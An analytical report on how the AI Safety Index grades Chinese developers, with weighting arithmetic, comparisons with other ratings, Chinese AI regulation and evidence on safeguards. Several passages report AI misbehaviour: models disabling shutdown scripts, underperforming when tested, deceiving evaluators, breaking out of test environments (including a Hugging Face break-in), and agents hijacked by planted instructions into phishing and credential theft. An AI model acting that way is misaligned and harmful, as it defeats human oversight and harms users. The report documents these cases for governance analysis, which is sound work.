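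Because of rounding, the frameworks domain could account for anywhere from 19% to 31% of the published December gap. Using the Chinese firms' numerical scores for the domain (0.88 for Z.ai and 0.55 for each of the others) narrows the range to 21–26%. The true share was probably a little lower than the letter grades suggest, but it still had a good chance of being the largest of any domain.

Changing the December grades would also have left the Chinese firms well behind. With Anthropic's C+ for frameworks, Z.ai would have risen from 1.12 to between 1.36 and 1.42, which would have put it in fourth place, ahead of xAI but well below Google DeepMind's 2.08. Even an A+ would have raised it only to 1.69. With the D+ that xAI had at the time, DeepSeek would have risen from 1.02 to between 1.15 and 1.21 and kept its overall D. Removing the frameworks domain would have reduced the gap between the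 groups from 1.31 to between 1.17 and 1.25, a small effect, though larger than in July.

The share fell by July mainly because the gap grew in other domains. The leaders' average overall score fell by 0.04, while the Chinese average fell by 0.30. Measured by letter grades, the gap grew most in Governance and Accountability, Information Sharing and Risk Assessment, and shrank slightly in Safety Frameworks. Rounding makes each domain's exact contribution uncertain, but at least about two-thirds of the increase must have come from outside Safety Frameworks.

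The comparison can go back to July 2025 for Z.ai and DeepSeek. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), their overall scores averaged 1.67 points below those of the US leaders. The gap fell to 1.28 points in December and rose to 1.64 in July 2026, although neither firm published a framework in that time.

### What equal weights allow

The six domains are weighted equally and grades range from 0 to 4.3 points, so any one domain can separate two companies by at most 0.72 points overall. That is 45% of the present gap between the US leaders and the Chinese firms. The frameworks grade accounts for less than this because no company received more than a B- for its framework. The difference between a B- and zero is worth at most 0.50 points overall, or just under a third of the gap.

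If all three US leaders had an A+ for frameworks and all three Chinese firms had zero, the domain would contribute 0.72 points to the overall gap. The leaders' better grades would also widen that gap, so the domain's share would be about 36% rather than 45%.

The ceiling limits how many points a domain can add to a gap, but one domain can still account for most of the gap if companies do equally well in the other five. That doesn't happen here because the Chinese firms are far behind in too many other domains. Finding the weight at which Safety Frameworks would account for exactly half the gap would show how much this result depends on the Institute's equal weighting of domains.

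Suppose Safety Frameworks has weight *w* and the other five domains share the rest equally. If *g* is the gap within Safety Frameworks and *m* is the average gap in the other five, Safety Frameworks accounts for half the overall gap when *w* × *g* = (1 − *w*) × *m*, which gives *w* = *m* / (*g* + *m*). With the July letter grades, *g* is 1.87 and *m* is 1.67, so the required weight is 47%, or 40–53% allowing for rounding. That is two and a half to three times the domain's current weight, and about as much as the other five domains combined. For December, the required weight is 36% using letter grades, or 37–43% using the Chinese firms' numerical scores.

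Such a weighting would barely change the size of the July gap. Calculated from the letter grades, the gap would grow only from 1.71 to about 1.76 points, because the Chinese firms are nearly as far behind in the other domains as they are in frameworks. The weighting would mainly change how much of the gap a reader attributed to frameworks.

Frameworks would matter less if each domain were weighted in proportion to its number of indicators. Safety Frameworks would then have a weight of 11%. The overall gap, calculated from the letter grades, would be 1.67 points, and frameworks would account for 12% of it.

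### Testing an index in other ways

Publishers of some other indices test these choices themselves. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, compared its weights for three groups of evidence (0.6, 0.1 and 0.3) with equal weights. It also tried ranking countries on indicators alone, and tried a different kind of average. These changes affected the results for a few countries, mostly in the middle of the ranking. Among the indicators, the share of low-carbon energy had the largest effect on the rankings, a combined shift of 34 positions.

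A weight as high as 0.6 for one part of an index therefore has precedent. If the AI Safety Index gave that weight to Safety Frameworks, the domain would account for 57% to 69% of the July gap. The Institute would need a strong reason to do this, since the domain covers only what companies publish about their policies, while Risk Assessment and Current Harms cover tests and results.

The other average in the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* is geometric. For the AI Safety Index, this would mean multiplying a company's six domain scores and taking the sixth root. An ordinary average lets a good score in one domain make up for a bad score in another, whereas a geometric average heavily penalises a score near zero. This could seem a better way to score a company that lacks something as basic as a safety framework.

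But it would do little to support the claim about missing frameworks. With the July letter grades, an F in any domain would give a company an overall score of zero. Six of the nine companies, including all three Chinese firms and Meta, failed Existential Safety, so they would score zero no matter how good their frameworks were.

Numerical scores give a fairer test because an F need not mean a score of zero. Z.ai's six scores from December have a geometric average of 0.98 and an ordinary average of 1.12. Raising its frameworks score from 0.88 to 2.3, the minimum for the C+ that each of the leaders received, would increase the geometric average by 0.17 to 1.15, compared with a gain of 0.24 under the Institute's method. Z.ai's lowest score was 0.33 for Existential Safety, so improving there would raise its geometric average the most.

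## How do other ratings treat a developer without a framework?

Other ratings of AI developers differ in how much weight they give frameworks. SaferAI, the nonprofit whose indicators the Index borrows, scores only frameworks and gives no rating to a developer without one. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard of companies' preparations for extreme risks, has no category for frameworks, but DeepSeek still came last in it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades how much companies disclose about their models and business, and very little of its score can depend on a framework. DeepSeek scored about as well as Meta in that index, and both DeepSeek and Alibaba scored higher than xAI.

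None of the three schemes scores Z.ai, and only Stanford's scores Alibaba. The comparison is therefore mostly about DeepSeek, the lowest-scoring of the three Chinese firms in the Index.

### A rating made entirely of frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's method, which bases 25% of a framework's score on each of four dimensions, namely risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Weights within a dimension vary. For risk identification, a SaferAI scoring sheet posted by the Future of Life Institute (2025) gives 40% to covering known risks, 20% to searching for unknown ones, and the remaining 40% to working out how a risk could turn into harm.

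Each of the 65 criteria gets a score between 0%, for a framework that does not mention the subject, and 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The Emirati company G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%. Meta got 21% and xAI 16%. The Canadian developer Cohere came last of the twelve with 8%.

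Stelling and colleagues rated only companies that had published a framework, so Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no rating, rather than a rating of zero. These results predate Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy. The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026, when the three Chinese firms still had no framework to rate.

If SaferAI applied its scale to a company with no framework, it would get 0% on every criterion. That would put it 8 percentage points below Cohere, 16 below xAI and 34 below Anthropic. The missing framework would explain the whole gap, but only because the scale measures just the framework.

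Leaving these companies out also spares them a bad rating. Stelling and colleagues hope that public ratings will push companies to improve by affecting their reputations, but a company that could rank last with a thin framework can avoid being rated by publishing none.

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents, including research papers and the reports that developers publish with new models, so a company without a framework could earn credit for tests it had described elsewhere. SaferAI later narrowed the scope to frameworks, partly because a framework is a lasting commitment, while a model report may describe something a company did once. It also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish a lot, and it found that model reports varied too much in depth to compare fairly. These are good reasons if the aim is to rate commitments, but the narrower scope makes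 the ratings a poor guide to what a company without a framework does.

A company could also raise its rating substantially without changing its practices. SaferAI calculates that a framework matching the best existing score on each criterion would score 51% overall, far above Anthropic's. A Chinese developer could in principle assemble such a document from its rivals' policies.

xAI's record shows how loosely the score and the practice can be connected. Its risk identification score was 5% on the July 2025 sheet and 22% in the later paper. In between, xAI had replaced its draft framework with a final version, which dropped specific capability thresholds that the draft had contained. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking skill. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, despite promising to share such results.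 Some of the rise may come from changes in scoring, since Meta's result in the same dimension fell from 33% to 23%.

### Ratings that hardly count frameworks

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, scores companies on public information about what they do to prevent extreme risks. He weights each category by its importance for safety and by how much the available evidence reveals. His scores from July 13, 2025 include DeepSeek:

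| Category | Weight | Average of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 35% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 54% | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 27% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
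| Planning | 6% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 22% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

"Scheming" here means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. "Extreme security" means protecting a model's weights and code against the most capable state hackers.

The category closest to a framework is Planning, which measures whether a company is ready for dangerous capabilities to appear soon. But OpenAI scored 0% in it despite its detailed Preparedness Framework, and so did Meta. Having a framework evidently earns a company few points there, so the lack of one is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's zero. Companies may earn points on some criteria in other categories for promises made in their frameworks, but Meta's 1% for risk assessment suggests that a framework without published tests earned little there too.

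Risk assessment accounts for about 46% of the gap between DeepSeek and the US leaders, and safety research for another 31%. In these categories, Stein-Perlman credits developers for testing models for dangerous capabilities, publishing research and helping outside researchers. DeepSeek would have had to do more of this work, or publish more of what it had done, to close most of the gap.

Three categories, with a combined weight of 45%, concern safeguards: preventing scheming, preventing misuse and preparing for extreme security. DeepSeek scored the same as Meta and xAI in all three. Meta had a framework at the time and xAI had a draft, yet Stein-Perlman found no more evidence of safeguards against extreme risks at either company than at DeepSeek. Meta finished ahead of DeepSeek mainly because of its safety research, and xAI mainly because it shared more information about risks.

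The exact numbers warrant some caution. Announcing the scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why, then, the site displayed so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. The two-point difference between DeepSeek and xAI means little, but the 21-point gap between DeepSeek and the US leaders is harder to dismiss.

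The scores also predate DeepSeek's V4 model, since Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues cite later figures of 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta, almost the same as in July.

Stanford's Transparency Index is newer and has a broader subject. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models leads the team, which spans several universities (foundation models are large general-purpose AI models). In December 2025 the team scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including Chinese companies for the first time. The average was 41. IBM got 95, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, so Meta must have scored between 31 and 33.

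IBM's result limits how much a framework can matter here. SaferAI does not count IBM among the twelve companies that have published a framework, so at most five of the 100 indicators can require one. A framework might make some others easier to satisfy, such as those on evaluating risks. But 34 of the indicators are about the resources used to build a model, including training data, computing power and energy, which a safety framework would not normally cover.

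By SaferAI's count, seven of the 13 companies had no framework, and they even scored higher on average than the other six, with about 46 points compared with about 35. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and such companies disclosed far more than those with consumer products. The difference in averages therefore doesn't mean that frameworks make companies secretive.

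Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* explains how it scored DeepSeek on each indicator. The first 15 indicators concern training data, and DeepSeek earned points on four of them, for explaining its use of AI-generated data and how it filters the data it collects. It lost points for not disclosing its main sources of licensed data, what it pays for them, or the name of the program it uses to gather web pages. Someone had asked for that name on the code-sharing site GitHub and received no reply. Publishing a safety framework would not have earned DeepSeek any of these lost points.

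Scoring higher than xAI on this measure does not show that the Chinese firms are safer. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of their models, which makes basic facts such as a model's size and architecture easy to find. OpenAI, Google and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models. However, the Chinese firms probably lost points because neither sent Stanford a report on its own practices. The researchers had to search for the information themselves, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Anthropic did not send a report either, but still scored higher than both.

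### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Share of score resting on a framework | Share resting on evidence of safeguards | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Z.ai | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI ratings, 2025 | 100% | None | No rating | No rating | No rating | 4th of 12 | Joint 8th |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 17% | Up to 21% | 8th of 9 | 6th | 5th | 4th | 7th |
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | At most 5% | None | About level with Meta | 10th of 13 | No rating | 8th or 9th | Joint last |
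| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | No category | 45% | 7th of 7 | No rating | No rating | 4th | Joint 5th |

The shares for safeguards are rough estimates. The AI Safety Index figure combines the Current Harms domain with the indicator on monitoring models inside the company, and assumes that reviewers weighted the indicators in that domain equally. It is an upper limit because Current Harms also covers subjects such as military use. SaferAI gives a quarter of its score to risk treatment, but it scores the safeguards that companies promise. Stanford gives points for describing safeguards, whether or not they work.

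If the missing framework were the main reason for DeepSeek's low scores, DeepSeek should come closest to the US leaders in the two schemes where frameworks count least. It does so in only one of them. In the Transparency Index, DeepSeek scores about 80% of the average for Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. In the AI Safety Index, it scores about 20% of the average for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in AI Lab Watch only about 5%.

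The rating of a developer without a framework seems to depend more on what the scheme covers than on how much weight it gives to frameworks. AI Lab Watch, like the AI Safety Index, covers dangerous-capability tests and safety research, and DeepSeek has little to show on either. The Transparency Index mostly covers other topics, and DeepSeek looks like an ordinary large developer there. The missing framework therefore cannot be the whole explanation for DeepSeek's low grades, although two schemes and one company are not enough to show how much it contributes.

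There is less evidence on Alibaba, but it supports the same conclusion. Alibaba ranked below Meta and above xAI in both the Transparency Index, where frameworks barely count, and the AI Safety Index, where they count for a sixth of the grade.

### The same public documents

All of these schemes depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so their results don't independently confirm one another. DeepSeek's 0% for risk assessment in AI Lab Watch could mean that it ran no relevant tests or that it published none, but either way DeepSeek is missing many documents besides a framework.

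The ratings also share some evidence. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's material on frameworks and, in its Existential Safety domain, Stein-Perlman's record of companies' safety research. The institute adds newer papers and covers companies he left out, but DeepSeek's poor results for research in his rating and the institute's still rest partly on the same list of publications. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than if each had gathered its own evidence.

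Tests that put questions directly to the models, such as the Center for AI Safety benchmarks that the Future of Life Institute uses in the Current Harms domain, depend much less on what a company discloses.

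## Do Chinese rules and industry pledges do the work of a company framework?

Chinese rules and pledges replace only a small part of a company framework. Regulators review AI services before launch and can keep them off the market, which is more power than a company's own policy gives any outsider. But they mostly check for prohibited content. On biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and loss of human control, China has official guidance and industry pledges, neither of them legally binding, and one detailed framework from a state-backed laboratory that the Index does not grade.

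### The argument that the state does this job

US developers wrote their first frameworks when no law specified how to handle a dangerous model, so each company had to set its own rules. Chinese developers already answer to a regulator. If the regulator decides what is safe enough to launch, a company's own framework may be redundant, and an index that deducts points for not having one partly measures how closely companies follow the American practice of self-governance. The Future of Life Institute conceded some of this in its 2025 caution about the Chinese grades.

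There is good evidence that Chinese companies take their regulators seriously. In *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* ("What the West has not understood about AI safety in China", a *Financial Times* column in Arabic translation), the China specialist Samm Sacks (2026) reports that many technology firms told her during a summer visit that they were worried about complying with a new regulation on companion chatbots. Some had removed their AI agents from app stores. She also reports that the Supreme People's Court ruled in September that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property. Companies that withdraw products to comply with a rule are more constrained than xAI, whose published thresholds the Index's reviewers judged effectively non-binding.

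These examples concern harm to individual users, but frameworks address harm on a much larger scale. The argument therefore depends on whether the state's rules also cover those larger dangers.

### What a developer must do before launch

In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI divides Chinese AI policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. The binding regulations include 2023 rules on generative AI services for the public. A provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which reviews the service before launch.

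To meet these duties, companies use a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse.

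Like a company framework, the state's review has a test, a pass mark and a consequence for failing, but a regulator makes the final decision instead of the company's leaders. Passing shows that a model rarely produces prohibited content, which may include some dangerous instructions. The test does not measure how much the model could help a skilled hacker, or whether it could evade its operators. Even Sacks, who thinks Western critics underrate Chinese safety efforts, writes that the review's main purpose is to check compliance with content controls.

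The rules also apply only once a model is offered to the public in China. They exempt development and internal use, whereas OpenAI's framework can require safeguards while a model is still in development. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released at the time.

CAC publishes the names of services that have completed the process, but no test results. Outsiders therefore can't see which questions a company asked or how close its model came to failing.

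A newer state project has the same emphasis. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had begun building a safety benchmark because existing ones did not meet governance needs. The benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Like GB/T 45654-2025, it covers 31 risks in five categories. The centre plans to test resistance to jailbreaks, which matters for any kind of misuse, but none of the six dimensions is about weapons or loss of control.

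### Whether any binding rule covers frontier risks

In the July 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute found that no binding national rule in China addresses frontier risks or sets out a process for assessing them. This still appears true in early December, although several measures cover related subjects.

AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, concluded that the AI article in China's revised Cybersecurity Law creates no new binding obligations for developers and mainly signals that AI matters to the government. The same issue covered a guide from TC260, the state standards committee, on classifying and responding to AI security incidents, but the guide barely touches on frontier risks.

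The ethics review measures of April 2026 go further. They require companies to set up AI ethics committees to review their projects, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. An internal committee that could stop dangerous work is one element of a framework, but it still needs to know what level of capability should make it act.

Legislation could eventually make up for the missing company frameworks. One headline in Concordia AI's October briefings is about AI laws drafted by experts, but such drafts have no legal force.

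Chinese officials have paid more attention to these dangers in 2026. In July, President Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. One contributor to the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, called this Xi's first known mention of that risk in relation to AI, but doubted that it showed concern about alignment in the technical sense. In September, according to Sacks, a report linked to CAC covered dangers ranging from attacks on critical infrastructure to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. It called for evaluations before deployment and monitoring afterward.

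This concern has not yet become a duty. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written after the Shanghai conference, reports that Chinese labs treat safety as a matter of compliance, while regulators concentrate on content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control. This seriously weakens the argument that state rules can substitute for company frameworks, because if companies do what regulators ask and regulators don't ask about frontier risks, nobody may be responsible for those risks.

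### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The most detailed official guidance is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which is for everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI. The committee released it on September 14 under CAC's direction, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported.

TC260 treats loss of control as a present concern. One of its five principles is to keep AI under human control at all times. It warns that a model trying to complete a task might take system privileges or outside resources without permission, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, and others that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores, which resembles the Hugging Face incident,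 though TC260 names no company. In the preface, the committee adds that AI has begun to improve itself and might advance faster than people can foresee or control.

Version 2.0 already covered the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), TC260 recognised both weapons misuse and loss of control as possible routes to catastrophe, and called for consensus-based guidelines on catastrophic risks. A year later, version 3.0 contains a similar call to "actively" study such guidelines, which suggests that they do not yet exist.

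The closest thing to a capability threshold is TC260's risk grading system, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* traces to the previous version of the framework. In version 3.0, the grade depends on what people use a system for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, and higher grades call for stronger measures.

A grade for intelligence could work as a capability threshold if TC260 named a dangerous ability, chose a test for it and set the score at which a developer must act. Neither the framework's principles nor the official accounts of it describe anything that specific. The other two criteria, use and scale, make sense for regulating products such as medical chatbots, but they are less helpful with a model that becomes dangerous in the laboratory, before it has any users.

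TC260's framework is also voluntary. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it still serves as a benchmark, which regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. It could therefore influence companies more than ordinary recommendations would.

The testing plan combines company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state radio network's website. That would go beyond most company frameworks, because OpenAI and its rivals largely judge their own compliance. But an official from a CAC technical centre says in the same report that China urgently needs regular professional testing of safety guardrails, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, so the checks are evidently incomplete even for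 these more familiar problems.

### Industry pledges and a Chinese template

The CAICT commitments come closer to a company framework because developers sign them. DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Singer found strong similarities with the Seoul commitments. In both, companies promise to attack their own models in search of severe threats ("red-teaming"), be open about what the models can do, and set up internal bodies responsible for security. The Chinese pledges cover data security and open-source models in more detail, but they lack red lines, the central element of the Seoul commitments. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted AI to help the economy.

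The pledges have some official weight. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the same industry alliance's earlier pledges became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies reissued the commitments in 2025 with slightly more on frontier risks. However, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. Thirteen companies have also signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to AI Safety in China.

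In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a risk management framework that comes much closer to a company framework. Its method is to identify which outcomes would be unacceptable, in what settings a model might cause them, who or what would pose the threat, and which abilities the model would need. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, while a "red line" calls for a halt to development or release.

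The laboratory has applied this method to models from Chinese and US developers. Its first tests, in 2025, covered seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the analysis.

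| Element | OpenAI's framework | State review before launch | CAICT commitments | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High and Critical levels for named capabilities | Pass marks for prohibited content | Pledge to define risk baselines, none stated | Yellow and red lines |
| Test | Dangerous-capability tests | Questions covering 31 risks | Pledge to red-team models | Tests in seven risk areas |
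| Triggered safeguard | Sufficient safeguards before release or during development | No public launch without approval | None tied to a threshold | Stronger safeguards at yellow, a halt at red |
| Decision-maker | OpenAI's leadership | The regulator | Pledge to appoint a leader for AI safety | The developer that adopts it |
| Publication | Framework and test results | Names of approved services | Text of the pledges | Framework and test results |

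The Shanghai framework has most of what the Index's reviewers look for, but it does not bind any of the firms they graded. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are not known to have adopted it. The laboratory can report that one of their models has crossed a yellow line, but it cannot make the company respond.

The framework's existence weakens the fairness argument. Two Chinese organisations, one of them state-backed, wrote it with explicit thresholds and published it in China, so the idea is hardly foreign to Chinese institutions. Z.ai also accepted the idea in principle when it signed the Seoul commitments.

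### Where the law asks for a framework

Chinese firms mostly lack the legal reasons that companies in other countries have to publish a framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so Z.ai and DeepSeek may well be exempt even if they do business in California. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Both laws also require companies to report serious safety incidents, as GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes.

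The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories promise to adopt a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. The code and SB 53 overlap enough that METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could write a single sample framework for both, marking the source of each clause.

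Whether a company has published a framework therefore depends partly on where it does business. The Future of Life Institute links recent updates by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching US and EU deadlines. But the three leading developers each published their first framework before California passed SB 53, so the law cannot explain why they have frameworks at all.

The French developer Mistral has signed the EU code but has published no framework. The code allows signatories to keep most of the document private, so Mistral may have sent the AI Office something that the Index's reviewers never saw. If so, its position is much like that of a Chinese firm that satisfies its regulator in private. The reviewers treated Mistral no more leniently than such a firm.

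### How the Index dealt with the objection

The Institute and its reviewers made some allowance for national differences through the notes on Chinese rules and the small credit for pledges and safety teams. That credit added at most 0.17 points to the overall score of Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

The reviewers were much less sympathetic to leaving safety to the government. The Future of Life Institute tells all three firms that deferring entirely to official guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. This is a reasonable criticism of their plans for such systems, because the binding rules contain no strategy for the firms to follow. It is less fair as a description of everything the firms do, since the Institute credits Z.ai in the same edition with some proactive safety research built into its products.

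Removing the Safety Frameworks domain would barely change the gap, so accepting the fairness objection in full would do little for the Chinese firms' overall position unless it also covered other domains. The objection is somewhat persuasive for Information Sharing and for Governance and Accountability, where reviewers reward voluntary disclosure and published whistleblowing policies. It is less persuasive for Risk Assessment, which all three firms failed, because it is fair to ask a company in any country whether it has tested its model for dangerous capabilities.

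### The problem of private compliance

A Chinese developer could reply that its regulator knows more than any outside grader. An official with access to a model and its test records can check claims that readers of a published policy must take on trust. Private review may therefore protect the public better than a vague framework that a company enforces on itself.

For frontier risks, this reply depends on facts that outsiders cannot see. CAC may question developers informally about weapons or loss of control, but nothing in its published requirements indicates that it does. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a developer that has satisfied the regulator on these points from one that was never asked about them.

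Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their models. Users and governments elsewhere therefore bear some of the risk but have no access to the regulator's findings. A review designed for chatbots in China may not cover what someone abroad could do with a modified copy. A published framework would at least let those users and governments see which dangers the developer had tested for and what result would have stopped the release.

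## What is known about the safeguards Chinese developers actually use?

Chinese developers do use safeguards, but outside testers have bypassed those of Z.ai and DeepSeek without much trouble. These two firms therefore probably don't have strong protections that their low grades fail to reflect. There is too little evidence to judge Alibaba Cloud's safeguards.

The evidence comes from test results that companies publish, their own descriptions of their practices, and outside tests of their models. Most of it postdates the Index's cut-off of June 3, 2026, so the July grades do not reflect it.

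### What the firms publish

In October 2026 the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reported on safety disclosures by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It reviewed 857 models that they released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives the main totals, and subtraction gives the two middle rows here:

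| What the developer published | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, but only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Something on safety, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| Nothing on safety | 813 | 94.9% |

SemiAnalysis could count only public results, so its count measures disclosure rather than how much testing took place. The companies may have tested any of the 813 models privately, and they must have tested some, since Chinese rules require a check for prohibited content before a public launch.

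The count also gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, so many of these were presumably small variants or specialised models, which pose less danger and get less attention. Six of the nine companies are not in the Index. Because the count covers only Chinese firms, it does not measure how much less they disclose than US firms do.

The timing is harder to excuse, because most of the 31 results came after launch, too late to inform the decision to release. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take back the copies people have downloaded, however bad the results.

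### What Z.ai says it does

Z.ai has described its safeguards in more detail than the other two graded Chinese firms. But the Safety Center it told the Institute about works on immediate product safety, and such a team might never check whether a model could help with a major cyberattack.

Z.ai faced that question on August 14, two months after the Index's cut-off, when it introduced a new flagship model, GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, it would test and strengthen the model's safety controls and give access only to selected security partners in controlled environments.

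Z.ai said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The same report quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed that no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing weights.

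Z.ai also published figures on the danger. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), the page that accompanies the weights, states that the model's cyber abilities developed faster than the company expected. It compares the model with its predecessor and two US models on three tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
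| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (869 attack tasks, six-hour limit) | 39 solved | 130 solved | 247 solved | 293 solved |

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so its cybersecurity gains came entirely from further training. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, but did not intend its ability to exploit them to rise so steeply. The company noticed this before it released the weights and changed its plans, which is a form of risk management even though it had no published framework.

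Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 shows how dangerous the model is but not how well its safeguards work. It does not report how often the model refuses harmful requests or how well it resists jailbreaks, whereas OpenAI published a refusal rate for Astra.

Z.ai released the weights on schedule on August 28. Cornelißen (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3* that outsiders could not judge what the company had achieved during the two-week wait. Z.ai had never said publicly what test result would have led it to wait longer.

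As a further safeguard, the licence requires companies that sell access to AI models and have annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review by Z.ai before they use GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause could improve security at the largest cloud providers, but smaller hosts don't need a review, and criminals would have no reason to follow the licence.

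### Whether the refusals hold

How often a model refuses harmful requests in tests depends on how hard the tester tries to get around its refusals. A model may refuse a plainly worded request but help when someone rephrases it.

NIST, the US standards institute, tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 with a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models in the test. NIST also tested for "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for a user. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents running on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' login details.

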